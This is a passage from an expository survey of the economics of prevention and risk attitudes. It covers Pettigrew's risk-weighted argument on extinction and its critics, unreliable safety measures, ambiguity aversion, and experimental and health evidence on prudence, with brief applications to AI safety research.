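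Suppose a birdwatcher can see 49 new species for certain or toss a coin for 100 or none, and each species gives the same pleasure. Expected utility favours the coin toss, which gives an average of 50. With k = 1.5, the coin toss is worth only 0.5¹·⁵ × 100, or about 35, so the birdwatcher takes the sure 49.

An example shows how the rule can count against preventing extinction. Suppose a long happy future has a utility of 100, a long miserable one has −100, and extinction and a long mediocre future each have 0. Prevention cuts the probability of extinction from 50% to 25% and raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. In this example, k = 2.

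| | Extinction | Mediocre | Happy | Miserable | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% | 6 | −3.32 |
| Prevention | 25% | 60% | 12% | 3% | 9 | −4.47 |

Without prevention, the chance of avoiding misery is 98% and the chance of happiness is 8%, so the value is −100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.08² × 100, or −3.32. The happy future gets a weight of 0.64%, and the miserable one gets 3.96%. Prevention raises the chance of happiness by four percentage points and the chance of misery by one, but it raises the weight on misery by more than the weight on happiness.

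Pettigrew uses more extreme numbers. The long happy and long miserable futures each last a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time. The happy one has a utility of 10¹⁹ and a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the miserable one has a utility of −10¹⁹ and a probability of 1 in 10 million. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 in 100, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre or shorter happy future with a utility of 10¹¹. A donation can raise or lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

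Under expected utility, a donation that prevents extinction adds about a billion years of extremely happy life on average. Under the risk-weighted rule with k = 1.5, that donation is worse than doing nothing, and a donation that makes a painless extinction more likely is better than either. The ranking changes when k is about 1.41.

### How much depends on the numbers

The decision rule does not by itself count against preventing extinction. If extinction is the worst outcome, survival gets a weight of (1 − p(e))ᵏ, and the first-order condition becomes

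k × [−p′(e)/(1 − p(e))] = u′(w − e)/[u(w − e) − u(ruin)].

Greater risk aversion (a higher k) then increases the value of each gain in the probability of survival, and so raises spending on prevention. Pettigrew's conclusion holds only if some possible future is worse than extinction.

This also depends on the happy future being very unlikely. Suppose it stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but both become more likely. Preventing extinction is again the better choice once the probability of the happy future is above about 1 in 10,000 for k = 1.5, or about 1 in 100 for k = 2. This is because the rule shrinks the weight on the best outcome much more when that outcome is rare than when it is fairly common.

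Pettigrew also found that with k at 1.5 or more, the conclusion holds for any initial probability of extinction. But at k = 1.5 it reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as its pleasures alone. If donors can improve the quality of the future as well as its chances of existing, a modest improvement is enough to favour the charity that prevents extinction at k = 1.5, but a much larger one is needed at k = 2.

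### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far, the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by asking whose attitude to risk should guide a choice that affects others. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope and cannot consult the others. Three of the eight would prefer to turn back, and five would prefer to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse people when a choice could seriously harm them. Since many future people will probably be risk-averse, even a donor who likes risk might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

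Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute this step in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. This duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

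Their second objection is that our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk those people will have. Suppose a couple can have a child now, whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up to be cautious, an attitude that favours waiting, while the second would grow up to like risk, an attitude that favours the gamble. Whichever child they have, the couple will have chosen wrongly according to a rule that follows the attitudes of the people affected.

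Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises a related problem. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to mean evaluating a gamble for each person and then combining the results. Pettigrew's method instead adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future and then applies the risk-weighted rule to the totals, which can give a different answer. In Mogensen's example, two policies always produce the same pair of winnings but sometimes differ in who gets which. Both people prefer the second policy, but a rule based only on total welfare ranks the two equally.

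The first method does not work for extinction, because most of the people concerned will exist only if humanity survives. Mogensen argues that someone who does not exist has no level of welfare, so we cannot say how good the gamble is for them. Pettigrew answers that we need to justify to others only our choice of the function r, and that a moral theory can settle how to value the outcomes. Mogensen replies that people whose shared preference we overrule would hardly accept this as respect.

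### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Even a very risk-averse donor need not favour extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that the donor could work directly against whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarian rule. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from miserable futures to good or mediocre ones is better than shifting it to extinction. They also argue that any realistic attempt to bring about extinction would probably involve violence, and could make a miserable future more likely if it failed.

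This objection is the most useful for practical decisions because it does not require us to settle which decision rule is correct. But it does not prove that every way of preventing extinction is good. A measure that saves humanity by giving one government permanent control over everyone else could still be worse than no measure. A donor who wants to prevent both extinction and misery must therefore consider how each measure affects both probabilities.

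Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction either. He says he does not know what overall conclusion to draw and hopes the paper will not change where anyone donates. He expects many readers to take the argument instead as a reason to reject the longtermists' account of what makes outcomes good, or their view that only outcomes matter.

### Rejecting the decision rule

Another response is to reject risk-weighted expected utility. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, considers this option. Suppose the birdwatcher faces two choices in a row. The first is between seeing 49 species for certain and visiting a reserve with 100 species if the migration has not started and none if it has. The second is between seeing another 49 for certain and visiting a reserve with 100 species if the migration has started and none if it has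 not. If the migration is equally likely to have started or not, a risk-averse birdwatcher who considers each choice separately takes the safe option twice and sees 98 species. Taking both risky options would have guaranteed 100.

Pettigrew answers that a birdwatcher who knows about both choices in advance will plan for them together and take the two risky options. If the birdwatcher does not know about the second choice, Pettigrew does not think the result shows that they are irrational. Someone who maximizes expected utility can also accept a pair of bets that together guarantee a loss, if new evidence changes their beliefs between them.

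Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a case that is harder to explain away. Our planet and a neighbouring one each have a civilisation. There is a 70% chance that both will become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias, worth −100 each. With k = 2, this gamble on a single planet is worth −2, so a decision-maker who follows the rule prefers an empty planet, worth 0. They can end life on our planet now, or wait to see whether technology will let them reach the neighbour and end life there too before ending it here. The technology has a 50% chance of working.

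If they act now, the neighbour's gamble goes ahead and the result is worth −2. Waiting gives a 15% chance of a dystopia on the neighbour, a 50% chance of an empty planet and a 35% chance of a utopia, and is worth −15.5. Under the rule, they should therefore not wait, although waiting could only let them stop a gamble they consider unacceptable. Adding the empty planet as a middle outcome cuts the weight on utopia from 49% to about 12%, but the weight on dystopia only from 51% to about 28%. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to give up the rule.

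Pettigrew had once opposed the risk-weighted rule. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2020) replies to arguments by Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. She maintains that people who follow the rule are rational too.

Returning to expected utility restores the case for preventing extinction under Pettigrew's numbers, but only because he assumes that a long miserable future is as bad as a long happy one is good. He takes the happy future to be a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Someone who follows expected utility but thinks the misery would be more than about a hundred times as bad as the happiness would be good will therefore still oppose a measure that raises both probabilities in proportion.

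## Unknown probabilities and safety measures that may fail

In the models so far, people know how likely a loss is and exactly what their spending will achieve. In practice, a sprinkler may fail during a fire, and experts may disagree about the chance of a fire. If a measure may fail, more risk-averse people no longer always spend more on limiting damage. If the probability of loss is unknown, people who dislike not knowing it may spend more or less on prevention, depending on whether the spending also narrows the range of possible probabilities.

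### Damage limitation that may fail

Briys, Schlesinger and Graf v.d. Schulenburg (1991), in *Reliability of Risk Management*, studied alarms, sprinklers and insurance policies that may not work when people need them. A sprinkler can fail because of a faulty sensor, a clogged pipe or low water pressure, and the owner finds out only during the fire. The worst outcome is then the full loss plus the wasted spending. If damage limitation fails with probability f, the person maximises

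p [f u(w − e − L) + (1 − f) u(w − e − L(e))] + (1 − p) u(w − e).

The last unit spent on a reliable measure always leaves the victim better off, but when an unreliable measure fails, that unit leaves the victim one unit poorer in the state where money is worth most. The same conflict makes the effect of risk aversion on prevention unclear.

In an example from Briys and colleagues, a person with wealth of 4 has a 20% chance of losing 2. Spending e on a safety measure shrinks the loss to 2 × exp(−e) if the measure works and does nothing if it fails. The person has exponential utility, and the table shows the best amount to spend.

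| Absolute risk aversion | Measure always works | Measure fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Spending on the unreliable measure peaks when absolute risk aversion is about 2.4, which at this level of wealth means a relative risk aversion of almost 10. Briys and colleagues admit that spending starts to fall only at levels of risk aversion that seem rather high in practice.

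But ordinary levels of risk aversion are enough when the loss is nearly total. An example is the earlier case of the person with 200 who has a 2% chance of losing 199 and can pay to halve the loss.

| Maximum payment to halve the loss | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure always works | 1.99 | 17.3 | 99.5 |
| Measure fails 10% of the time | 1.79 | just under 1 | 0.68 |

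A 10% chance of failure reverses the order because, as with prevention against the same loss, paying 1 could leave the victim with nothing. Damage limitation is therefore an advantage to very risk-averse people facing near-total losses only if it is almost certain to work, or if they can pay for it without using money they would need to survive.

Insurance can fail too. Briys and colleagues report that 55 of about 2,500 American property and casualty insurers became insolvent between 1985 and 1987. A more risk-averse person may buy less cover from an insurer that might not pay. Insurance and damage limitation are substitutes when both are reliable, but unreliability can make them complements. Courbage and colleagues explain that when insurance becomes more expensive, people buy less of it and bear more of the loss themselves. They may then also spend less on a sprinkler that might not work,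 so that they have more money left in the worst outcome, where there is a fire and the sprinkler fails.

### Doubt about how well a measure works

Prevention can also fail without the buyer ever finding out. A household that isn't burgled cannot tell whether its alarm deterred anyone. Under expected utility, however, only the average probability of loss matters. If a device cuts the probability from 20% to 10% when it works but fails half the time, the average probability is 15%, so the device is worth as much as one that always cuts the probability to 15%. Similarly, a test that misses half of all dangerous AI models is worth as much as a measure that reliably halves the probability of releasing one.

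In *Should We Do More When We Know Less?* (2018, published 2021), Li and Peter kept the average effect of the measure the same to separate this kind of doubt from a simple loss of effectiveness. They found that doubt then lowers willingness to pay for damage limitation but does not affect it for prevention.

In the earlier example, a person with logarithmic utility who has 200 and a 20% chance of losing 100 would pay 14.6 to halve the loss or 12.1 to halve its probability. If the reduced loss is equally likely to be 10 or 90, rather than always 50, they would pay only 13.0 because the uncertainty adds risk to their wealth after a loss. If the reduced probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, they would still pay 12.1 because the overall probability of loss is still 10%.

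The best level of damage limitation is harder to predict, because uncertainty also gives a prudent person a reason to prepare more. If the uncertainty about the loss doesn't depend on how much they spend, each unit of spending is as effective as before. But the uncertainty raises the expected marginal utility of money after a loss, so a prudent person spends more. If the uncertainty is about how well the measure works, each unit of spending achieves most when the victim has more money left and needs the help less, which weakens the case for spending more. Li and Peter find that greater uncertainty can justify more spending, but only under conditions on both the person's preferences and the measure.

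According to Courbage and colleagues, Hiebert found in 1989 that more risk-averse people still spend more on damage limitation than less risk-averse people when only the size of the original loss is uncertain. They may spend less when the effectiveness of the measure is uncertain, because extra spending then widens the gap between the outcomes when the measure works and when it fails.

### Disliking unknown probabilities

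All of this assumes that people treat an uncertain probability as equal to its average, but many do not. Suppose one lottery pays a prize with a probability of one half, and another pays it with a probability of either one quarter or three quarters, each equally likely. The overall chance of winning is the same, but many people prefer the first lottery. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

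In 2005, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a now common way to model choices when probabilities are unknown. The person calculates expected utility under each possible probability, applies an increasing function Φ to each result, and averages the transformed values. If Φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with the average probability. If Φ is concave, the person gives extra weight to the probabilities under which they would be worse off.

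Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 200 and may lose 100. The probability of loss is 10% under one scientific model and 30% under another that is equally credible, so the average is 20%. Suppose also that Φ(U) = −exp(−10U), where U is expected utility. Expected utility is lower by 0.2 × ln 2 under the 30% estimate, which makes Φ four times as steep there. When considering a small change, the person therefore acts as if the higher estimate had an 80% chance of being right, and the probability of loss were 26%.

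Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, show that ambiguity aversion works like this kind of pessimism. When there is only one possible loss, pessimism always favours damage limitation, because the benefit comes if the loss occurs, which now seems more likely. In the example, the person would pay 0.41 to make the loss one unit smaller, compared with 0.33 for someone indifferent to ambiguity.

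It matters which estimate a preventive measure improves. Each measure in the next table cuts the average probability by one percentage point, so someone indifferent to ambiguity would pay 1.16 for any of them.

| Measure | Cut if the 10% estimate is right | Cut if the 30% estimate is right | Willingness to pay under ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut under both | 1 point | 1 point | 1.10 |
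| Same proportion under both | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.43 |
| Works only if the danger is low | 2 points | 0 | 0.44 |
| Works only if the danger is high | 0 | 2 points | 1.76 |

A measure that lowers the probability of loss by the same amount under both estimates has the same benefit as before, but its cost seems higher because the person thinks it more likely that they will pay and still suffer the loss. A measure that lowers the probability by the same proportion also seems more costly, but it lowers the probability more under the estimate that worries the person most. In this case, the extra benefit is larger than the extra cost.

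### Spending that also narrows the range of probabilities

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that greater ambiguity aversion raises spending on prevention, while Alary and colleagues gave conditions under which it lowers that spending. The results differ because the two papers consider different ways that spending can change the possible probabilities of loss. Snow assumed that spending cuts them all in the same proportion, which also moves them closer together. Alary and colleagues studied spending that cuts them all by the same number of percentage points, or that moves them further apart.

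To see why Snow's assumption gives a clear answer, write each possible probability as m q(e), where m is larger for more pessimistic estimates and q(e) falls with spending. If g and b are again wealth without and with the loss, the net gain from one more unit of spending under a given estimate is

m {−q′(e) [u(g) − u(b)] − q(e) [u′(b) − u′(g)]} − u′(g).

A person who is indifferent to ambiguity stops spending when the average of this expression across the estimates is zero. Since u′(g) is positive, the part in curly brackets must be positive too, so the net gain increases with m. An ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to estimates with a larger m and therefore gains from spending more. This result holds without any condition on prudence or on the size of the probability.

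If spending cuts every probability by the same amount instead, the net gain is smaller under the more pessimistic estimates, because the person is then more likely to pay and suffer the loss anyway. Ambiguity aversion therefore lowers spending. In models with several possible outcomes, Alary and colleagues find an exception, which can arise when a person is trying to prevent a moderate loss while also facing a small chance of something far worse. Money can then be worth less on average after the moderate loss than otherwise, so putting extra weight on that loss makes spending on prevention seem like a smaller sacrifice.

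Many measures lie between these cases. According to Peter, Peter and Toquebeuf found in 2020 that ambiguity aversion lowers prevention if ambiguity shrinks too slowly with spending, compared with the person's risk aversion. They used a different model of ambiguity, in which people attach weights to events that need not behave like ordinary probabilities. A simplified calculation shows where the comparison comes from. Suppose an ambiguity-averse person adds a(e) to the probability of loss because they do not know it exactly. At the level of spending that is best without this addition, they gain from spending more if

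−a′(e)/a(e) > [u′(b) − u′(g)]/[u(g) − u(b)].

The left side is the proportion by which one more unit of spending reduces the addition. The right side is close to absolute risk aversion when the loss is small. It is 0.0072 for a person with logarithmic utility and outcomes of 200 and 100. Ambiguity aversion therefore raises this person's spending if one more unit of spending reduces the addition by more than about 0.7%, and lowers it if by less.

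It is hard to say which assumption is more realistic in general. A stronger lock probably prevents more burglaries in a dangerous neighbourhood than in a safe one, as Snow's assumption requires. An untested technology may instead leave people less sure of the probability. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015), people without access to insurance spent less on precaution when the probability was ambiguous.

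### Paying before the uncertainty matters

The negative effect of ambiguity aversion comes from the cost that falls on victims. If people pay one period earlier out of a certain income, this cost no longer depends on which estimate is right. Peter describes a 2016 model by Berger that studies this case. The person maximises

u(w₁ − e) + Φ⁻¹(average of Φ(U)),

where U is expected later utility under each estimate. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns the average back into units of utility, so that the person can compare it with the utility of consumption now.

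If spending cuts every probability by the same amount, it adds the same amount to U under every estimate. How much an ambiguity-averse person values this depends on how their ambiguity aversion changes as their prospects improve. If it declines, a condition known as ambiguity prudence, they spend more than someone indifferent to ambiguity. Suppose the two estimates give later expected utilities of 1 and 4, and Φ is the natural logarithm. The person values the prospect at 2, the square root of 1 × 4. Adding 0.1 to both utilities raises this value by about 0.12, to 2.12, instead of by 0.10, because the person now minds the difference between the estimates less. With the exponential Φ used earlier, ambiguity aversion does not change with the person's prospects, so the gain would be exactly 0.10.

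If spending also brings the possible probabilities closer together, ambiguity-averse people have a further reason to pay in advance. Prudence similarly raises spending in Menegatti's two-period model, where the probability is known.

Climate policy is a natural application because climate models disagree about the danger. The 2017 study of emission cuts by Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni distinguishes policymakers' dislike of risk from their dislike of not knowing which climate model is right. Ambiguity aversion and ambiguity prudence both favour deeper cuts if these bring the models' estimates of the probability of catastrophe closer together. However, ambiguity aversion weakens the case for cuts that prevent catastrophe only according to the more optimistic models.

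### Distorted probabilities and loss aversion

People may also misjudge probabilities that they have been told exactly. Under rank-dependent utility theory, people give an outcome more or less weight than its probability warrants, depending on how good it is compared with the others. Konrad and Skaperdas found their probability threshold, described earlier, under the dual theory, a special case of this one. Courbage and colleagues report that Konrad and Skaperdas also studied the general theory. They found that more risk-averse people still always spend more on limiting damage, even if they face other risks, but that the effect of risk aversion on prevention is clear only when the loss is very unlikely or very likely.

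The value someone places on prevention depends on how much it changes the weight they give to the probability of loss. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount but treats a probability of 1% as 5%, 20% as 26% and 30% as 32%. They would pay up to 5 to remove a 1% chance of losing 100, although this reduces the expected loss by only 1. They would pay at most 6 to cut the probability from 30% to 20%, although this reduces the expected loss by 10, because they treat the 10-point reduction as 6 points. Peter reports that Han Bleichrodt regards this insensitivity to changes in probability as a root cause of too little prevention in health.

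*Risk Apportionment* (Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger, 2017) finds that, under the dual theory, an independent background risk raises spending on prevention if the third derivative of the weighting function is positive. It is positive for common functions that overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

Loss aversion means that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Its effect on prevention depends on what they count as a loss. In a 2021 model by Macé and Peter, people compare each outcome with what they expected. Peter reports that this model again produces a probability threshold and that loss aversion makes people overreact to unlikely risks. In a simple version with a loss L of probability p, disappointment adds p(1 − p)L to the expected loss, because a loss disappoints people to the extent that they expected to avoid it. A small cut in the probability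 is then worth L[1 + (1 − 2p)] per unit of probability. For a loss of 100, this is 1.98 per percentage point when p is 1%, but only 0.20 when p is 90%.

Bleichrodt instead assumes that people compare outcomes with the most they could guarantee themselves. Someone who spends nothing on prevention is sure to have at least w − L. If they spend e and the loss happens anyway, they have w − L − e and count e as a loss. Peter reports that loss aversion always lowers spending on prevention in this model.

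### Research that reveals the danger of AI

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and some safety research aims both to estimate that probability and to reduce it. Such research resembles Snow's case if it reduces the probability most when the probability is highest. Suppose two equally credible estimates put the probability of a catastrophe at 2% and 20%. If research halves whichever probability is correct, the possible values become 1% and 10%. The gap between them shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, so ambiguity aversion is a reason to spend more on the research.

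This assumes that spending cuts the high probability in the same proportion as the low one. Measuring the danger is not enough, because if tests show that the higher estimate is right and developers release the system anyway, the probability of catastrophe is still 20%. The assumption holds only if developers act on the results, for example by delaying a system that fails its tests, and if their methods still work on the most dangerous systems. Safety methods that work on weak systems but fail on highly capable ones would lower the 2% and leave the 20% almost unchanged. Ambiguity aversion would then be a reason against paying for them, even if they reduced the average probability.

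A weaker assumption is enough if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The dead have no use for the money spent on prevention, so extra weight on the higher estimate makes prevention seem cheaper rather than more expensive. Ambiguity aversion then favours even a measure that cuts both probabilities by the same number of percentage points. Courbage and colleagues describe a similar result from Treich (2010), who found that ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life whenever an extra unit of money is worth more to a person alive than dead.

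Learning about the danger before making an irreversible decision can also be valuable to someone who is indifferent to ambiguity. Courbage and colleagues give the example of a project that brings 1 now and later either gains or loses 3, with equal probability. Starting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting until the later result is known gives up the immediate benefit but is worth 1.5 on average, because the project goes ahead only if it will gain 3. Releasing an AI model's weights for anyone to download is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies.

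Better information need not lead to more spending on prevention. Peter describes a model by Immordino in which better information about the size of a loss can raise or lower prevention in general, but lowers it when absolute risk aversion is constant. Li (2021), in *Opening up the black box*, finds that prevention becomes more efficient when people can better predict whether it will succeed, but that this knowledge does not necessarily make them better off if the risk is insurable.

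## What experiments and health data show

Several studies have compared people's attitudes to risk with how much prevention they choose. More prudent people generally choose less, as the one-period model predicts. Results for risk aversion are mixed, and little evidence supports the prediction that prudence raises spending when people pay in advance.

### Measuring prudence with pairs of lotteries

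Researchers usually measure prudence by offering people pairs of lotteries that resemble the coin-toss arrangements A and B. *Prudence and Prevention* (Mayrhofer and Schmitz, 2020) lists five pairs that Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen gave to 3,547 people in the Netherlands in 2009. In one pair, a coin toss pays €90 or €60, and the person must choose whether a second toss, which adds or removes €20, applies to the €90 or to the €60.

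| Second toss applies to | Possible payoffs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €90 | 110 (25%), 70 (25%), 60 (50%) | 75 | 425 |
| €60 | 90 (50%), 80 (25%), 40 (25%) | 75 | 425 |

A prudent person applies the added risk to the higher payoff, €90. About 45% of the Dutch participants made the prudent choice all five times, which gave them the highest possible prudence score. Noussair and colleagues measured risk aversion in a similar way, by counting how often someone preferred a sure payment of €20 to €40 over a coin toss for €65 or €5. In a laboratory study, *Prudence, Emotional State, Personality, and Cognitive Ability*, 35 of 83 participants made the prudent choice all ten times and another 39 made it six to nine times.

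The prudence score does not measure the strength of a person's prudence. Under expected utility, even a slightly prudent person should make the prudent choice every time, and an imprudent person should never make it. A score of two or three may therefore reflect mistakes or confusion. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, add that some people may simply dislike lotteries with several stages. Schneider and Sutter instead asked each person to choose 18 times between a sure amount and a simple coin toss, estimated a utility function from the answers, and calculated u‴/u′.

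### A loss today or a week later

*Prudence and prevention* (Krieger and Mayrhofer, 2017) reports an early laboratory experiment in which prudent participants chose significantly less prevention than the others. Risk aversion had no significant effect. The prudence result fits the one-period model, and the risk aversion result does not contradict it, because greater risk aversion can raise or lower spending on prevention in that model.

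Masuda and Lee (2018), in *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, tested whether the timing of the loss matters. They gave 119 participants in Osaka and Seoul 1,100 tokens each and a chance of losing 800, worth about $15. Participants could spend up to 300 tokens on prevention, which lowered the probability of loss to

p(e) = 200/(200 + e).

Participants who spent nothing on prevention were certain to lose 800 tokens. Spending 200 tokens, the best choice for a risk-neutral person, reduced the probability of the loss to 50%, and spending the maximum reduced it to 40%. For 69 participants, the loss could happen on the day they paid for prevention. The other 50 received another 1,300 tokens a week after paying and could lose 800 of them then.

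A risk-neutral person in the second group would have 900 tokens on the first day and an average of 900 a week later, which satisfies Menegatti's assumption of even consumption. Prudent people should therefore spend more than 200 tokens if the loss comes later and less than 200 if it comes on the same day. The table compares the average choices with three calculated benchmarks. The benchmark for logarithmic utility assumes that a person considers only the money in the experiment. The last benchmark assumes that a person values money in proportion to its amount but slightly distorts probabilities.

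| | Loss on the same day | Loss a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 200 | 200 |
| Logarithmic utility | 96 | 212 |
| Distorted probabilities | 181 | 181 |
| Participants' average | 180.5 | 182.8 |

People with higher prudence scores spent less in both groups, and the timing of the loss made almost no difference. When the loss came a week later, participants who made all ten prudent choices spent about 160 tokens on average, and those who made five or fewer spent about 270. When it came on the same day, the averages were about 169 and 261. The same-day results support Eeckhoudt and Gollier, while the results for the later loss contradict Menegatti. Risk aversion had no significant effect in either group once Masuda and Lee accounted for age, gender and attitudes to delay.

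The shortfall below 200 is weaker evidence than the lack of a gap between the groups. For the later loss, the shortfall is significant only at the 10% level, and impatience explains part of it. Participants valued money a week later about 5% less than money on the same day, and a risk-neutral person with that preference would spend about 190.

Masuda and Lee suggest that participants distorted probabilities. In their model, a person treats a probability q of escaping the loss as

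exp(−(−ln q)^α),

where α is between zero and one. If α is 1, there is no distortion. With a lower α, people pay too little attention to changes in the middle of the range. An α of about 0.9 gives the 181 tokens in the table, because the person then treats a one-point rise in a 50% chance of escape as a rise of about 0.9 points. Such a person also prefers the prudent lottery in every pair that Masuda and Lee used, even though their utility function is a straight line and has no third derivative to speak of.

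This explains the low spending and the high prudence scores together, but not why people with lower scores spent more, since every α below 1 implies a perfect score. Masuda and Lee also acknowledge that their experiment could not test the explanation. Prudence over total wealth cannot explain a difference of 100 tokens between participants either, even if they thought of their savings outside the laboratory. Peter's model does predict that prudence lowers spending on preventing a later loss if people can save. But someone with logarithmic utility and savings of $10,000 would spend almost exactly 200 tokens in either group, because the curvature of utility hardly matters when only $15 is at stake.

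### Likely and unlikely losses

The effect of risk aversion should depend on how likely the loss is. Masuda and Lee could not test this because the probability of loss in their experiment never fell below 40%. Lambregts and colleagues (2021), in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, varied it from 10% to 90%. They offered 117 students in Rotterdam insurance that might fail to pay. Such insurance works like prevention because the buyer always pays the premium and is less likely to bear the loss.

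In one choice, a student had a 10% chance of losing €17.50 and could pay €1.40 for full insurance that failed 20% of the time. Buying it lowered the chance of an uninsured loss from 10% to 2%, and the price equalled the reduction in expected loss. The students received €25 in advance to cover any losses.

More risk-averse students bought the insurance more often, and more prudent students bought it less often. The effect of risk aversion was stronger when Lambregts and colleagues looked only at loss probabilities of one half or less. This result supports the prediction of a probability threshold more directly than the other experiments do, although they did not locate the threshold for any particular pair of people.

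Lambregts and colleagues also tested how people respond to unknown probabilities. Students bought less insurance when they did not know how likely it was to fail. They bought more when the failure rate was known but the loss probability was not, as long as the loss probability was 40% or less. This fits Snow's result, because insurance with a known failure rate cuts every possible loss probability in the same proportion. However, individual students' ambiguity aversion did not explain these differences.

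The results are harder to reconcile with distorted probabilities. Most students avoided risk when a loss was unlikely and sought it when a loss was likely, which is the usual sign that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If they had valued money in proportion to its amount, they should have bought the insurance more often against unlikely losses, but they bought it more often against likely ones. Distorted probabilities therefore fit the average spending in Masuda and Lee's experiment but not the pattern of purchases in this one.

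### Flu vaccination and cancer screening

Flu vaccination is a form of prevention that researchers can observe outside the laboratory. In the published version of *Prudence and Prevention*, Mayrhofer and Schmitz (2025) matched the Dutch prudence scores with participants' own reports of flu vaccination in the same survey panel. They found that among people who were over 60 or chronically ill, those who were prudent were less likely to have a flu shot. They found no such link among younger, healthy people, few of whom get vaccinated.

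The 2020 working paper gives detailed results for 2,038 people over 40. Of those aged 60 and over, 74% had received a flu shot in the past year. Each additional prudent choice out of five was associated with a vaccination rate 1.4 percentage points lower. People who made four or five prudent choices had a rate 7.5 points lower than people who made none or one, after Mayrhofer and Schmitz accounted for age, health, income and other differences. Both results are significant only at the 10% level.

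The difference was larger, at 22.6 points, among people aged 41 to 59 with a chronic illness or poor health, but this comparison includes only 153 people and its 95% confidence interval runs from 46 points lower to 1 point higher. Answers to a separate question about the past six years gave stronger evidence. Among people aged 60 and over, each additional prudent choice was associated with 0.12 fewer flu shots, compared with an average of 2.5, a result significant at the 5% level.

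These findings match the direction of the one-period prediction, but the mechanism may be different. In the model, prudent people avoid prevention because they want to keep the money in case the loss happens anyway. The Dutch health system offers free flu shots to people over 60 and people with certain illnesses, so refusing one saves them no money and spares them only the trip, the discomfort and any side effects. Prudence in choices about money may also differ from prudence in choices about health.

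Risk aversion had no clear link with vaccination. It also had no positive link with mammograms, cervical smears, lung X-rays or other cancer tests, which Mayrhofer and Schmitz count as damage limitation because they catch an illness early. This second finding contradicts the theory's clearest prediction, that more risk-averse people spend more on making a loss smaller. But medical guidelines largely determine who has some of these tests, so personal preferences matter less. For example, almost all mammograms in the sample were for women between 50 and 70.

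### Prevention in teenagers' daily lives

Schneider and Sutter studied a wider range of behaviour among 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all aged 10 to 18. They asked about prevention with an immediate benefit, such as packing food for a long journey, and with a later benefit, such as working for good grades to keep career options open. The table shows the change in behaviour, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in each attitude to risk, with standard errors in brackets.

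| | Prudence | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention with an immediate benefit | −0.12 (0.03) | +0.12 (0.06) |
| Prevention with a later benefit | +0.01 (0.04) | +0.17 (0.06) |

The negative effect of prudence on immediate prevention fits the one-period model. For later prevention, the effect is close to zero, which supports neither Menegatti's prediction that prudence raises spending nor Peter's prediction that it lowers spending when people can save. More prudent pupils scored lower on an index of smoking, drinking and compulsive phone use. Since smoking does most of its harm years later, this result is closer to Menegatti's prediction, although giving up a cigarette means sacrificing pleasure rather than money.

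The study also suggests why earlier research often found no effect of risk aversion. Risk aversion and prudence tend to go together (correlation 0.56) but affect immediate prevention in opposite ways. A simple measure of risk aversion alone had almost no link with immediate prevention (0.02), but the link rose to 0.08 when Schneider and Sutter also accounted for prudence. A count of prudent lottery choices, like the one in the Dutch data, had no significant link with either kind of prevention.

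All these answers are self-reported, and working for good grades does much more than prevent a loss. The results are therefore more useful as evidence that prudence matters for behaviour than for estimating how much someone would pay to make a particular loss less likely.

### The prevention puzzle

In the lecture *The prevention puzzle* (2022), Han Bleichrodt asked why economic theory gives so little guidance on prevention, fifty years after Ehrlich and Becker's model. He concluded that the effect of risk aversion is complicated, but that prudence, loss aversion and insensitivity to changes in probability contribute to too little prevention.

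This insensitivity matters because most prevention reduces a risk without removing it. In *When Risk Perception Gets in the Way*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues give this insensitivity as the main reason people do too little to protect their health.

Why people spend little on prevention matters for policy. If a well-informed person declines prevention because they would rather keep the money for a possible loss, a government has less reason to interfere. If they decline because they underestimate how much the measure helps, better information or a subsidy could make them better off by their own standards. We can't tell which explanation is right from low spending alone, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how well distorted probabilities predict what people do.

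### Rare catastrophes that affect everyone

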